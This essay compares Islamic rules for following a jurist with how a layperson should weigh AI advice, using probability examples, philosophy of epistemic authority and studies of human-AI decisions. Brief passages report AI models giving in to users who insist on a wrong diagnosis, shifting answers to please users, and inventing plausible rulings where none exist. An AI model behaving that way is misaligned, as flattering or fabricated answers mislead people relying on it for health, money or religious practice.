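Al-Ghazali required more of the muqallid, who should go back to both jurists, tell them that their rulings conflict and that he considers them equals, and ask what he should do. If they still disagree, he may choose, because he can't ignore the question. In *Following a Jurist (Taqlīd)*, Sistani also allows him to choose freely, but only if neither jurist is more careful than the other. Even then, a muqallid who is unsure which form of the traveller's prayer he owes must pray both.

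The patient's case differs from al-Juwayni's island because the medicines may interact whether or not she can find out. But she can copy al-Ghazali's second visit by going back to each chatbot and asking which facts its answer depends on. The two may disagree because one assumed that the cold remedy contains a decongestant and the other didn't, which she can settle by reading the packet. She should not tell either chatbot what the other said, because it may then change its answer only to match what she seems to want.

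If the advisers still disagree and she has no reason to prefer either, each answer has about a 50% chance of being right. She should then choose the one that would do less harm if it were wrong, which means skipping the cold remedy.

### Asking until someone says yes

Many jurists worried more about people who chose the easiest ruling on every question than about a single convenient choice. In the eleventh century, Ibn Hazm reported that scholars agreed to forbid this practice. But two centuries later, al-Qarafi allowed people to seek out easy rulings if they kept within his two limits.

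One way to stop the practice is to bind each layperson to one school of law. In *'Âmmînin Mezhebi Kendisine Danıştığı Müftînin Mezhebidir' Kaidesi Bağlamında Günümüzde Âmmînin Taklid Meselesi*, a Turkish study of taqlid by laypeople, Aslan (2023) finds that most jurists don't require this. Those who do, including al-Juwayni and al-Ghazali, mainly fear that people will otherwise hunt for easy rulings. Aslan also tells how the caliph al-Mansur offered to impose Malik's law book on everyone. Malik refused because people in different regions were already following the different reports taught by the Prophet's companions who had settled there.

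Al-Baji described how people hunting for opinions in this way came to a mufti with a problem, often about an oath they had sworn, and asked whether there was another opinion or perhaps a dispensation. They saw nothing wrong with asking, and al-Baji blamed other jurists for not objecting often enough.

An AI user can now do the same in a few minutes. Suppose she asks five AI advisers about a bad plan, such as putting her savings into a friend's restaurant. If each adviser wrongly approves bad plans 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one approves it. With ten advisers, that chance rises to 65%.

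How much an AI adviser's approval is worth depends on how it was obtained. Suppose half the plans people ask about are good, and each adviser independently approves 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. If a woman asks one adviser about a plan and it approves, her husband can be 90% confident that the plan is good. If she was willing to ask up to five advisers, stopping at the first yes, and tells him only that an AI system approved, he should be 71% confident. If she tells him that four refused before the fifth agreed, his confidence should fall to about 0.1%.

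Asking five advisers is not itself a mistake. If she follows the majority, she will accept a bad plan less than 1% of the time. Real systems share many errors, so the majority is less reliable than this, but it is also harder to find one system that disagrees with the rest. If all five always gave the same answer, she would accept a bad plan 10% of the time under either method.

Asking the same system five times also does less damage than asking five independent systems. Suppose a system always rejects 85% of bad plans, always approves 5%, and approves or rejects the rest at random, with equal probability each time. A bad plan then has a 10% chance of being approved in one attempt and about a 15% chance of being approved at least once in five.

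Rephrasing a question can do more harm, because the user may reveal the answer she hopes to hear. AI models sometimes gave in to simulated patients who merely kept insisting on a wrong diagnosis. Rephrasing helps if it adds a relevant fact, such as that the restaurant has lost money for two years. If it adds only how much she believes in her friend, she is asking the AI to approve what she already wants to do.

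People don't always want an adviser to agree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants preferred an AI adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from the one those values favoured. This is encouraging, but they were only reading advice on dilemmas, and someone who has already promised a friend money may be less open to an alternative.

### Advice pieced together

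A layperson can also go wrong by following a different scholar on each part of the same act. A follower of al-Shafi'i asked al-Qarafi whether he could adopt Malik's view that clothes stitched with pig hair are pure. Al-Qarafi said he could, but warned him he would then have to wash for prayer as Malik required. Al-Shafi'i allowed a worshipper to wipe only part of his head, but Malik did not. If the man wore the garment and wiped only part of his head, both scholars would reject his prayer, Malik because of the washing and al-Shafi'i because of the garment. Al-Qarafi suggested the man might be better off staying with his own school.

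The man's prayer could still be valid, but only if Malik was right about the hair and al-Shafi'i was right about the washing. Suppose someone thinks the two schools are equally likely to be right on each point, and that the points are independent. A man who follows either school on both points relies on one lenient ruling, so his prayer has a 50% chance of being valid. If he takes the lenient ruling from each, the chance is 25%. If he wipes his whole head and wears another garment, his prayer is valid whichever school is right on each point.

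Mixing advice from different AI systems can be riskier than following any one of them, because each part may have been safe only alongside something else in the same plan. Suppose a self-employed plumber has $30,000 in savings and spends $3,000 a month. One system tells him to pay $20,000 off his mortgage and keep the insurance that replaces his income if he is ill. Another tells him to cancel the insurance, which is expensive, and keep all his savings in case he can't work. He likes the smaller mortgage and the lower bills, so he pays off the $20,000 and cancels the insurance. If he then falls ill, he has no insurance and only enough savings for about three months.

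Either plan would have got him through six months of illness. Because he combined parts of both, he has $10,000 and no insurance, and runs out of money in the fourth month. Each part came from an AI system's recommendation, but neither system would have recommended the combination. He could have avoided this by following one plan throughout, or by asking one of the systems about the combined plan.

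### A chatbot against a pharmacist

Two studies of how people respond to human and AI advice give the patient little help in deciding which to follow, because neither shows which adviser was right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a comparison in which identical advice changed people's beliefs by similar amounts whether it was labeled as human or AI. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures, including willingness to rely on it. The difference in willingness to rely was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. The difference in readability was twice as large, so people may have been responding partly to the writing.

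The patient has to compare how accurate the two advisers are on questions like hers. The system is right on 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and the hospital pharmacist is right on 99% and 80%. If their errors are independent, then when they disagree on a yes/no question, the pharmacist is right 67% of the time on easy questions and 73% of the time on hard ones.

The question is also more likely to be hard when the two advisers disagree. If one question in ten is hard, they will disagree on about 7% of all questions, and roughly six in ten of those disagreements will be over hard ones. A patient who can't judge the difficulty of her own question can therefore learn something about it from their disagreement.

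Being human isn't enough reason to trust the pharmacist over the system. If she were right 90% of the time and the system 98%, the system would be right in about 84% of their disagreements. AI systems nearly tied with professional forecasters but did poorly on Epoch AI's office tasks, which suggests that the better adviser may differ by field.

Al-Ghazali's sign of the better physician, that the weaker one defers to him, works here only when the human expert defers to the AI. If the pharmacist reads the chatbot's reasons, checks a reference work and says she was wrong, that is good evidence for the chatbot's answer, because she knows the subject and may not enjoy admitting a mistake. If the chatbot changes its answer when told that a pharmacist disagrees, the patient learns much less, because AI systems also change their answers when people who know nothing about medicine disagree. The patient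 would learn more by showing the pharmacist the chatbot's answer and asking what is wrong with it.

### Choosing the adviser first

The jurist Abu Bakr Ibn al-'Arabi once asked al-Ghazali whether a follower of Malik could adopt al-Shafi'i's more lenient view on a single question. In his reply, which Yusuf translates in *Taqleed*, al-Ghazali says a layperson should choose his imam as a traveller finds a good doctor in a strange land, by listening to what people say, seeing whom most of them visit, or asking one or two people he trusts. He should then follow that imam on every question. Al-Ghazali rejects any later claim by the layperson that his imam is wrong on one point, because a layperson has no way of knowing.

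Al-Ghazali's rule is too broad for AI systems, which can be excellent at algebra and poor at tax law, but a user can apply it to one kind of question at a time. This has the advantage of choosing an adviser before she knows which one will tell her what she wants to hear. A workable procedure has four steps.

1. Before asking, she chooses the adviser with the best evidence of accuracy and honesty on that kind of question.
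2. If she wants more opinions, she decides in advance how many to get and how she will settle a disagreement, and then counts every answer.
3. If the advisers conflict and she has no reason to think one is better, she asks each which facts its answer depends on. If that doesn't settle the matter, she takes the option that costs less if it turns out to be wrong, and chooses freely only if the costs are about equal.
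4. She changes advisers only because of something she has learned about the adviser, such as a new test result, and never just because she dislikes an answer.

The woman selling her flat could follow these steps with two AI systems. Suppose one says that she qualifies for the tax exemption now and the other says that she should wait six months, and she thinks they are equally likely to be right. If she sells now, she has a 50% chance of ending up $20,000 worse off than if she had waited, an expected loss of $10,000. If she waits, she has a 50% chance of spending $2,000 for nothing, an expected loss of $1,000, so she should wait.

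She should wait even if the better system tells her to sell. If that system is right 95% of the time, the other is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the better one still has a 32% chance of being wrong when they disagree. Her expected loss is then about $6,400 if she sells and $1,400 if she waits.

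## How much weight the advice should get against one's own judgement

A layperson's own judgement can conflict with an adviser's. Suppose pharmacists have tested the patient's chatbot and found it reliable. It tells her that she can combine her two medicines, but she remembers her bad night on a similar remedy. According to preemption, the chatbot's advice should replace that memory as a reason for any belief about the combination. According to the total evidence view, she should weigh the two together, treating the advice as a strong reason and the memory as a weaker one.

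### From obeying the law to believing an expert

Preemption began as a theory of political authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that when people accept an authority, its directives replace their own reasons for acting. Linda Zagzebski, who extended the idea to belief in 2012, gives the example of a driver at a red light. He may be in a hurry and may also fear a fine, but if he accepts the law's authority, he stops because the light is red. He still knows that he is late, but he doesn't weigh that against the light.

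Zagzebski thinks a person should treat someone as an authority on a question if she conscientiously judges that believing them is more likely to give her the truth than working it out herself. The authority's belief then replaces her other reasons for believing or doubting the claim, but not her reasons for trusting the authority. This replacement is called preemption. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing a claim because the authority does, and preemption has to keep evidence about the authority separate from evidence about the claim.

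The main argument for preemption is Raz's track-record argument, which Lackey quotes at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose a person knows that an authority is wrong less often than she is. She makes up her own mind on each question, then gives the authority's view some extra weight. When this changes her mind, she is wrong only as often as the authority, but when she still disagrees, she is wrong as often as before. Raz concludes that she can match the authority's record only by following it every time.

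Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which people and rats had to predict whether a red or a green light would flash. If green flashes 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time and red the rest. If their choices are unrelated to the order of the flashes, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

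### When the user disagrees with the AI

The formula for two disagreeing advisers also works when the user is one of them. Suppose an AI adviser answers yes/no questions correctly 95% of the time, a user does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, they will disagree on 410. The AI will be right on 380 of those, or 92.7%, and the user will be right on the other 30.

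The result changes if the user is more reliable on the point at issue. Someone who has lived with a penicillin allergy for 20 years may be right 98% of the time about whether she has reacted to a particular drug. When she and the same AI disagree about this, the AI is right only 28% of the time.

| How often the user is right | AI right when they disagree | AI right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
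| 60% | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| 80% | 82.6% | 98.7% |
| 90% | 67.9% | 99.4% |
| 95% | 50.0% | 99.7% |
| 98% | 27.9% | 99.9% |

The user who is right 60% of the time should follow the AI whenever they disagree, as Raz says. If she overruled it in a random fifth of their disagreements, her accuracy would fall from 95% to 88%.

But her own view still affects how confident she should be. If she relies only on the AI's verdict, she will be 95% confident whether or not she agreed with it beforehand. If she counts her own view too, she will be 96.6% confident when they agree and 92.7% when they don't. Suppose she would take a tablet at a 4% risk of error but not at a 7% risk. Relying only on the AI, she would make the same choice whether or not she agreed with it, but if she counted her own view, she would refuse the tablet when she disagreed, even though the AI would still probably be right.

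The patient can treat her bad night in the same way. Suppose she had no idea beforehand whether the combination was safe for her, and a night like that is three times as likely if it is unsafe as if it is safe. The chatbot's yes makes the odds 19 to 1 that it is safe, and her memory of the night reduces them to 19 to 3, or about 86%. She should still think the combination is probably safe. But she doesn't need the cold remedy, and a 14% risk may put her off when a 5% risk would not.

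A user could also follow the AI except on questions she knows more about. Suppose she is right 98% of the time on a tenth of her questions and 60% of the time on the rest, while the AI is right 95% of the time on all of them. Relying on herself for that tenth raises her overall accuracy only from 95% to 95.3%. If she also mistakes an equal number of ordinary questions for ones she knows more about, her overall accuracy falls to 91.8%. An exception raises her chance of being right by 3 percentage points if she does know more than the AI and lowers it by 35 if she doesn't, so making exceptions improves her accuracy only if more than 92% of them are justified.

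She can gain much more from making exceptions if the AI lacks a fact that she has. If she hasn't mentioned her allergy, and the AI is therefore right only half the time on those questions, making exceptions helps as long as more than 42% of them are justified. Mentioning the allergy and asking again is even better.

### Objections to preemption

Lackey argues that Raz's track-record argument doesn't support preemption even if it is sound. The rats would do just as well if they weighed all their evidence and always found the case for green stronger. Likewise, a person can follow an authority every time because its opinion outweighs her other reasons, without setting those reasons aside.

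She also argues that following an authority except when it is clearly wrong gives a better record than following it every time. She is right arithmetically, but the exception is hard to apply well, and a user who often misjudges when the AI is wrong will do worse than one who never overrules it.

Zagzebski accepts that people may reject an outrageous claim. If a doctor told a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life, the patient could conclude that the doctor was no longer an authority. Lackey replies that the advice seems outrageous only because of what the patient already believes about pills. If the doctor's word has replaced those beliefs as reasons, the patient has nothing left to judge the advice by.

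Some people have also learned to trust the wrong authorities. A person who grows up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's leaders are more likely to be right than she is, and by Zagzebski's test she would be rational to believe them. Jäger (2022) answers in *Epistemic Authority* that someone is an authority only if they really are much better placed to know. The leaders would then not count as authorities, but, as Jäger admits, this doesn't help people who can't tell that they have chosen badly.

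Lackey's later work on "predatory experts" concerns real experts who abuse the trust their knowledge brings. Jäger gives the example of Larry Nassar, the national medical coordinator for USA Gymnastics, who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. If a patient sets aside her own sense that something is wrong because a respected doctor calls it treatment, she loses the evidence most likely to protect her.

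Honest experts may also miss something. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculations, he decided to fly at 9,500 feet over a certain point. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and set off in his own plane without explaining. Bocheński followed him. The instructor was probably right, but Bocheński could not know whether the instructor had considered the reasons for the higher route.

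Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption by limiting an authority's domain. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and doesn't see it. They say the layperson may count what she sees as evidence, because looking is at least as good a method as the astronomer's and the question therefore no longer falls within the astronomer's expertise. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would also lose authority on the question if the layperson looked up and saw the comet. The defence also makes preemption safer by no longer applying it where it would do harm. If a question lies outside the authority's domain whenever a layperson has good enough evidence on it, preemption no longer forbids her to use that evidence.

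### When the expert already agrees

Katherine Dormandy objects that preemption requires people to replace their own reasons even when they already agree with the authority. If a person has an independent reason for her belief, that reason and the authority's opinion together support it better than the authority's opinion alone. In the table, for example, the AI's answer is right 95% of the time overall, but 96.6% of the time when the user who is right 60% of the time has reached the same answer.

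Defenders of preemption reply that the authority has often already considered the layperson's reason, so she would be counting it twice. Jäger answers that "this reason supports the belief" and "an expert holds the belief partly for this reason" are different pieces of evidence. They are, but one may still add little to the other. If the chatbot took the patient's bad night into account before it said yes, the 95% may already reflect it, and she shouldn't reduce it to 86%. So she needs to know whether she told the chatbot about that night.

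Dormandy and Jäger also object that preemption makes people give up good grounds for their beliefs. Zagzebski says that people need not ignore their own reasons, only stop basing the belief on them. Jäger doubts that people can do this, because it is hard to keep thinking a reason is good while giving it no influence on what one believes.

Arnon Keren defends preemption by appealing to trust. When someone tells us something, she invites us to trust her, and trusting her means relaxing our precautions against her being wrong. If we keep weighing our own evidence as a precaution, we haven't fully accepted the invitation. Jäger replies that Keren still has to show when such complete trust is rational, and that trust comes in degrees, so a person can relax some precautions and keep others. The argument also has little force for AI if some critics are right that people can rely on a machine but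 can't trust it.

Jäger's own main objection is that people sometimes want to understand a subject, not only to have the right answer. A good teacher wants her pupils to see which of their reasons are good, which are bad, and why, rather than drop them all and adopt hers. Jäger calls someone who helps others in this way a Socratic authority, after Socrates, who helped people think without claiming to know the answers.

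A student learning pharmacology therefore has reason to argue with a chatbot that is almost always right. The patient has less reason to, because she only wants to know what to do tonight. Jäger and Dormandy both allow preemption in some cases, such as when a person is completely clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable. If the patient had no memory of the bad night, she would have almost no evidence of her own to set aside, so she should do nearly the same thing on either view.

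### Whether an AI system can be an authority

This dispute applies to AI only if an AI system can be an authority. The philosopher Rico Hauswald thinks some can be "artificial epistemic authorities". On his account, an authority has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, but it doesn't need to have beliefs or intend to communicate them.

Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems cannot be experts, however accurate their predictions, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. But they think that if a person learns to use such a system well, the two together can be both an expert and an authority. *New Publication*, a notice about the paper from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, adds that on this view AI by itself can have only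 weak authority in certain contexts.

The proposal works better for a radiologist than for a patient. A radiologist may combine her own understanding with an AI system's accuracy and so perform better than she or the system would alone. A patient who asks a chatbot about drug interactions has no understanding of them to contribute. By this standard, she and the chatbot together would probably not count as an expert, although its answer to her might be right as often as its answer to a pharmacist.

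In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) argues that large language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. Hauswald asks, in the title of a reply published by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". Philosophers use "bullshit" for talk produced without regard for the truth. Such talk could still be reliable if the process behind it happened to favour true statements. Accountability is useful even so, because it gives an AI company a reason to check its system.

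Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that people who compare AI with human experts needn't be claiming that AI is an expert, only that it can be a source of authority and trust. This fits Grundmann's example of Max, who isn't an expert but is worth asking because he passes on a brilliant friend's answers. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis from 2026, argues that revising such concepts to suit AI does little to settle the important questions. The patient's question is one of these, since she can't learn how often the chatbot is right by deciding what to call it.

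### Lange's rule

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems can be authorities but rejects what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons. He sees the view's appeal, since a narrow, well-tested system doesn't get tired and may be much more accurate than any human expert. But he thinks three of the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI.

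Authorities miss things. Lange expects users to assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know. That assumption is dangerous for the patient, because a chatbot can't consider a bad night she never mentioned.

People can also become stuck with bad authorities. AI systems can influence what users see and read, and Lange thinks they give fewer signs of error than people do, because they don't hesitate or show self-doubt. This is less true of current chatbots, which can say they are unsure and often show their reasoning, but neither sign is reliable.

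His remaining worry is that preemption removes a person's own reasons without supplying others. A doctor who accepts an AI system's unexplained diagnosis no longer relies on her own medical reasoning and doesn't know what the system relied on. This example best fits image classifiers, which don't give reasons. Chatbots do, but a patient who can't assess those reasons gains little from them.

Lange calls his alternative a total evidence view. A user should normally defer to an AI authority, but should withhold or reconsider her deference in four circumstances:

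- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has an independent reason that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This rule gives much the same results as preemption. When none of the four circumstances applies, the user defers, as Zagzebski would advise. If the system is outside its field or keeps making errors, a defender of preemption would say that it isn't an authority on the question. If two authorities disagree, the user can't follow both on either view.

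Zagzebski would have the user set aside her independent reason, at least while she still regards the system as the better guide, whereas Lange would have her use it. Constantin and Grundmann might reach Lange's result by saying that the user's evidence takes the question outside the system's domain. So the practical difference may be limited to cases like the bad night, in which the user knows something relevant about herself but not enough to answer the question.

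Even in those cases, Lange's rule doesn't determine how much weight her reason should get. On a full total evidence view, she would always weigh it, as in the calculation for the bad night. His rule works more like a switch that is normally set to "defer". This is easier to use than a calculation and may serve a layperson better, because people rarely know the probabilities. But the switch can turn off too easily, since almost anyone can think of something that the chatbot plausibly didn't consider, such as a cousin who once took both medicines. Lange allows the user to give the system her reason and ask for a new assessment, which is usually the best way to find out whether the reason matters.

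The patient can apply the last two conditions herself, since she knows whether her pharmacist disagrees and what she has left out of her question. She needs other people for the first two, because she can't tell where the chatbot's competence ends or recognise a pattern of errors in its answers about drugs. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard for an authority, though some medical imaging systems come close. A general chatbot with no published test on drug interactions wouldn't meet it, so the default of deferring wouldn't apply.

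### "Consult your heart"

Taqlid resembles preemption because a muqallid who has found his jurist doesn't weigh the fatwa against his own reading of the Qur'an. Bhojani and Clarke compare taqlid with Raz's theory of authority.

But under the Arabic version of Sistani's handbook, people don't have to follow the jurist when they already know what the law requires, whether by intuition or from ordinary sources that leave them sure. Many of his followers don't know about this exemption. It surprised people when Bhojani and Clarke mentioned it at community meetings, and a smartphone app of Sistani's rulings had left it out.

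Two interviewees had reached similar conclusions about shaking hands with someone of the opposite sex, which Sistani's rules generally forbid. An IT specialist had looked into the reasons for the ban and decided they didn't apply to him. A dental hygienist, who liked rules to be black and white, would shake a man's hand if he offered it, because she also had a duty not to offend people. The IT specialist was replacing the jurist's judgement with his own, whereas the hygienist was deciding how two rules she accepted applied to a particular situation, which no jurist could do entirely for her.

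A well-known saying of the Prophet seems to go much further. Yaqeen Institute's *Follow Your Heart or Trust the Scholars?* (2026) recounts that when a man named Wabisa came to ask about right and wrong, the Prophet tapped him on the chest and told him three times to ask his heart. He said that sin is what unsettles the soul, even if people give you fatwas again and again. Fadel took the title of his study of the muqallid from this saying.

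The Yaqeen Institute rejects a literal reading of the saying, which would let anyone overrule any jurist. In a longer version of the story, the Prophet goes on to forbid the meat of domestic donkeys and of animals with canine teeth, which suggests that he didn't mean the heart to decide matters on which the law is clear. Not every heart is like Wabisa's, either, since a person may mistake a wish, a habit or his friends' opinion for conscience. The institute therefore applies the saying only to doubtful cases and to people who have trained their consciences.

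Al-Khatib (2021), in *Consult Your Heart*, gives more weight to the inner sense. He argues that although Islamic law focused on outward acts and jurists' reasoning, it never ignored people's inner moral judgement, and left room for ordinary individuals to practise a form of ijtihad. On this reading, the heart is a source of moral judgement in its own right, as conscience is in Western ethics.

The clearest case for overriding an authority rests on knowledge the authority lacks, as well as on conscience. The Prophet warned people who brought disputes to him that he might rule for whoever argued better. If he awarded someone what belonged to another, that person must not take it, because it would be a piece of the Fire. A man who wins his neighbour's field this way may know that the boundary was somewhere else. The judge is better at law, but Lange's fourth condition applies exactly to the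 man because he knows a fact that never came out in court.

The patient's bad night is also something she knows and the chatbot may not. A vague dislike of tablets isn't evidence of this kind. The Yaqeen Institute cites a rule that a worshipper who merely suspects he has broken wind, and so lost his purity, should keep praying until he hears a sound or notices a smell. Similarly, a patient could ask herself whether her unease comes from something that happened to her and, if so, tell the chatbot or her pharmacist what it was.

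The institute also advises people to be suspicious of a ruling that favours their interests, so unease about a convenient answer deserves more attention than unease about an inconvenient one. If the patient skips a cold remedy because she is uneasy about the chatbot's assurance that it is safe, she will have a blocked nose. But if she takes a combination of drugs on a hunch that the chatbot's warning is wrong, she could seriously harm herself.

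### How people weigh AI advice

People working with AI often perform worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found this on average, though people with AI still did better than people alone. Combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Raz's argument predicts the latter result for people who keep overruling an adviser more accurate than they are. Most of the systems tested are now obsolete, but the problem has continued with newer ones.

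Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Given the same descriptions directly, language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The gap arose partly because users often left out important details, and partly because they didn't always adopt a correct suggestion when they got one. The models, which included GPT-4o, are no longer current.

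Doctors can rely on AI too much. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors saw suggestions without errors and scored 84.9% on average. The others saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. All of them had taken a course on using AI, which evidently didn't protect them from the AI's mistakes.

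Telling people to trust AI more, or less, won't correct both kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. In the experiments with factual questions and entrance exam problems, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. If they trusted the AI more, they would accept more of both. Users would gain more from knowing when the AI is weak or lacks information, since that is when their own judgement might improve on its answer.

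### Losing the ability to disagree

A person who always defers may gradually become worse at judging for herself. Lackey warns that someone who stops gathering evidence because an authority has spoken will have little evidence of her own if she later rejects that authority. Lange worries that doctors, lawyers and engineers may lose the skill to check an AI system's recommendations.

There is some evidence that doctors lose skill after they start using AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations carried out without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The study had no comparison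 group of doctors who never used AI, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. Another group used a version that guided them with teacher-designed hints instead of giving complete answers. This group did even better in practice, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared.

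Lange's rule may protect experts' skills less than he hopes. He thinks it protects them because experts have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. But a pharmacist who reads the chatbot's answer first and then looks for an objection will usually find none, and she gets little practice at working out drug interactions herself. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer only because a colleague told her so. The colleague is right, but Matilda hasn't seen the test results and couldn't answer the patient's questions. A pharmacist who has come to depend on a chatbot is in much the same position.

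She could instead write down her own answer before looking at the chatbot's, and consult a reference work whenever they differ. Suppose she is right on 90% of yes/no questions, the chatbot is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 14% of questions. If the reference work settles those correctly, the only remaining errors will be on the 0.5% of questions that both got wrong. Comparing answers would therefore catch nine in ten of the chatbot's errors, even though she is less accurate than it is.

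If lack of practice reduced the pharmacist's accuracy to 80%, she would have to look up 23% of questions instead of 14%, and twice as many errors would get past her. A layperson who guessed at random would have to look up half of the questions and would still miss half of the chatbot's errors. The patient therefore benefits from her pharmacist's habit of thinking first, even though the patient has no such skill to lose.

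## A test case: asking AI for Islamic legal rulings

Millions of Muslims now ask language models what Islamic law requires of them, according to *Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Jurists have long compared the mufti to a physician, and they now have to say whether an AI system can do the mufti's job.

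The answer depends on what the user asks for. Suppose a woman fasting in Ramadan has a blocked nose and wants to use a nasal spray. If she asks what the jurist she follows has ruled about sprays, the chatbot only has to find his ruling. If she asks what the leading scholars say, it has to summarise several rulings fairly. If she asks whether the spray breaks her fast, it has to choose an answer or work one out, which is a mufti's job. Many people will ask that last question even if they only want their own jurist's answer.

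### What fatwa bodies have ruled

In *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's official fatwa authority, tells a person who often consults AI that relying on it for a fatwa is impermissible. Dar al-Ifta doesn't object to AI in general, but it finds that AI answers may be right, wrong or contrary to settled rulings, and that the applications follow no sound method for deriving law. They also can't account for how time, place and personal circumstances affect a ruling. On this last point, it cites al-Qarafi, who wrote that applying a ruling based on custom after the custom has changed goes against consensus. Aaj News's *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) reports a similar ruling against relying entirely on AI to interpret the Qur'an.

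Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, says in *Resolving Family Issues* that AI can play a supporting role by locating texts, summarising scholars' positions, explaining terms and translating, but cannot issue a fatwa. According to Fazal's *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence*, ‘Ayyad's predecessor, Shawqi ‘Allam, similarly told the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, that a mufti may use AI to research a fatwa but that nobody may delegate the fatwa to a robot. The Academy's own *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not mention fatwas. It permits AI by default under six conditions, including a lawful purpose and transparency.

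The website Questions on Islam, in *Is it permissible to ask religious questions to artificial intelligence?*, permits asking AI in order to learn, but not acting on the answer as if it were a fatwa. This distinction is hard to apply to the fasting woman, who is asking because she has to decide whether to use the spray.

In Malaysia, preachers need official credentials. Azmi, in the South China Morning Post, describes the debate over two AI preachers, "AI-Dr Munir" and "AI-Dr Munirah", built with ChatGPT and more than 9,000 articles by a former mufti of Kuala Lumpur. *Artificial Intelligence in the Realm of Fatwa* (Meerangani, Rosele and colleagues, 2026) recommends AI as a reference tool for muftis, subject to *tabayyun*, the Qur'anic duty to verify an untrustworthy person's report before acting on it. One author works in the Federal Territories mufti's office, but the study itself is not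 a ruling.

Some religious bodies have built their own AI systems. In November 2026 Muhammadiyah, one of Indonesia's largest Muslim organisations, launched ChatHPT, which answers questions about worship, daily life and fatwas (Berita Harian, *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah*, 2026). *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) lists a chatbot from the Fatwa Council of the United Arab Emirates that draws on a fixed set of approved material, and Saudi robots in Mecca's Grand Mosque that can connect pilgrims to a scholar by video. ‘Ayyad has also said that fatwa councils should supervise AI fatwa systems so that technology companies do not control them.

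### Finding a ruling that a jurist has already given

The fourth ruling in the chapter on taqlid in Sistani's *Islamic Laws* allows a follower to learn a jurist's fatwa from the jurist himself, two upright people, someone whose word the follower trusts, or the jurist's manual. The chapter doesn't mention AI, but asking AI for a ruling raises a similar problem.

A chatbot cannot be one of the two upright people, because upright people keep the law and the law requires nothing of a chatbot. It comes closer to being someone whose word the follower trusts, since Sistani does not separately require that person to be upright, but he presumably has a human in mind.

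The chatbot is best compared to the manual. A book cannot be pious, and Sistani requires only that the follower can be confident it is correct. If the chatbot shows the fasting woman her jurist's own words and the number of the ruling, she can check them against the manual. The jurist has done the legal reasoning and remains responsible for it, so the chatbot only needs to find the right passage, not to be learned or upright.

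Fazal describes an early twentieth-century debate among jurists about whether they could accept religious reports sent by telegraph, such as sightings of the new moon. Unlike a telegraph, which passes on someone's words, a language model usually generates its own. AI-Dr Munir can produce sentences the former mufti never wrote, and a listener can't tell which of its opinions are his unless it quotes the article.

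A system that reports one jurist's rulings also has to decline to answer when he hasn't given one. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, and the jurist's manual covers 800 of them. If the system reports the manual correctly for 95% of those 800 and makes up a plausible ruling for each of the other 200, it misstates the jurist's position in 240 of its 1,000 answers, or 24%.

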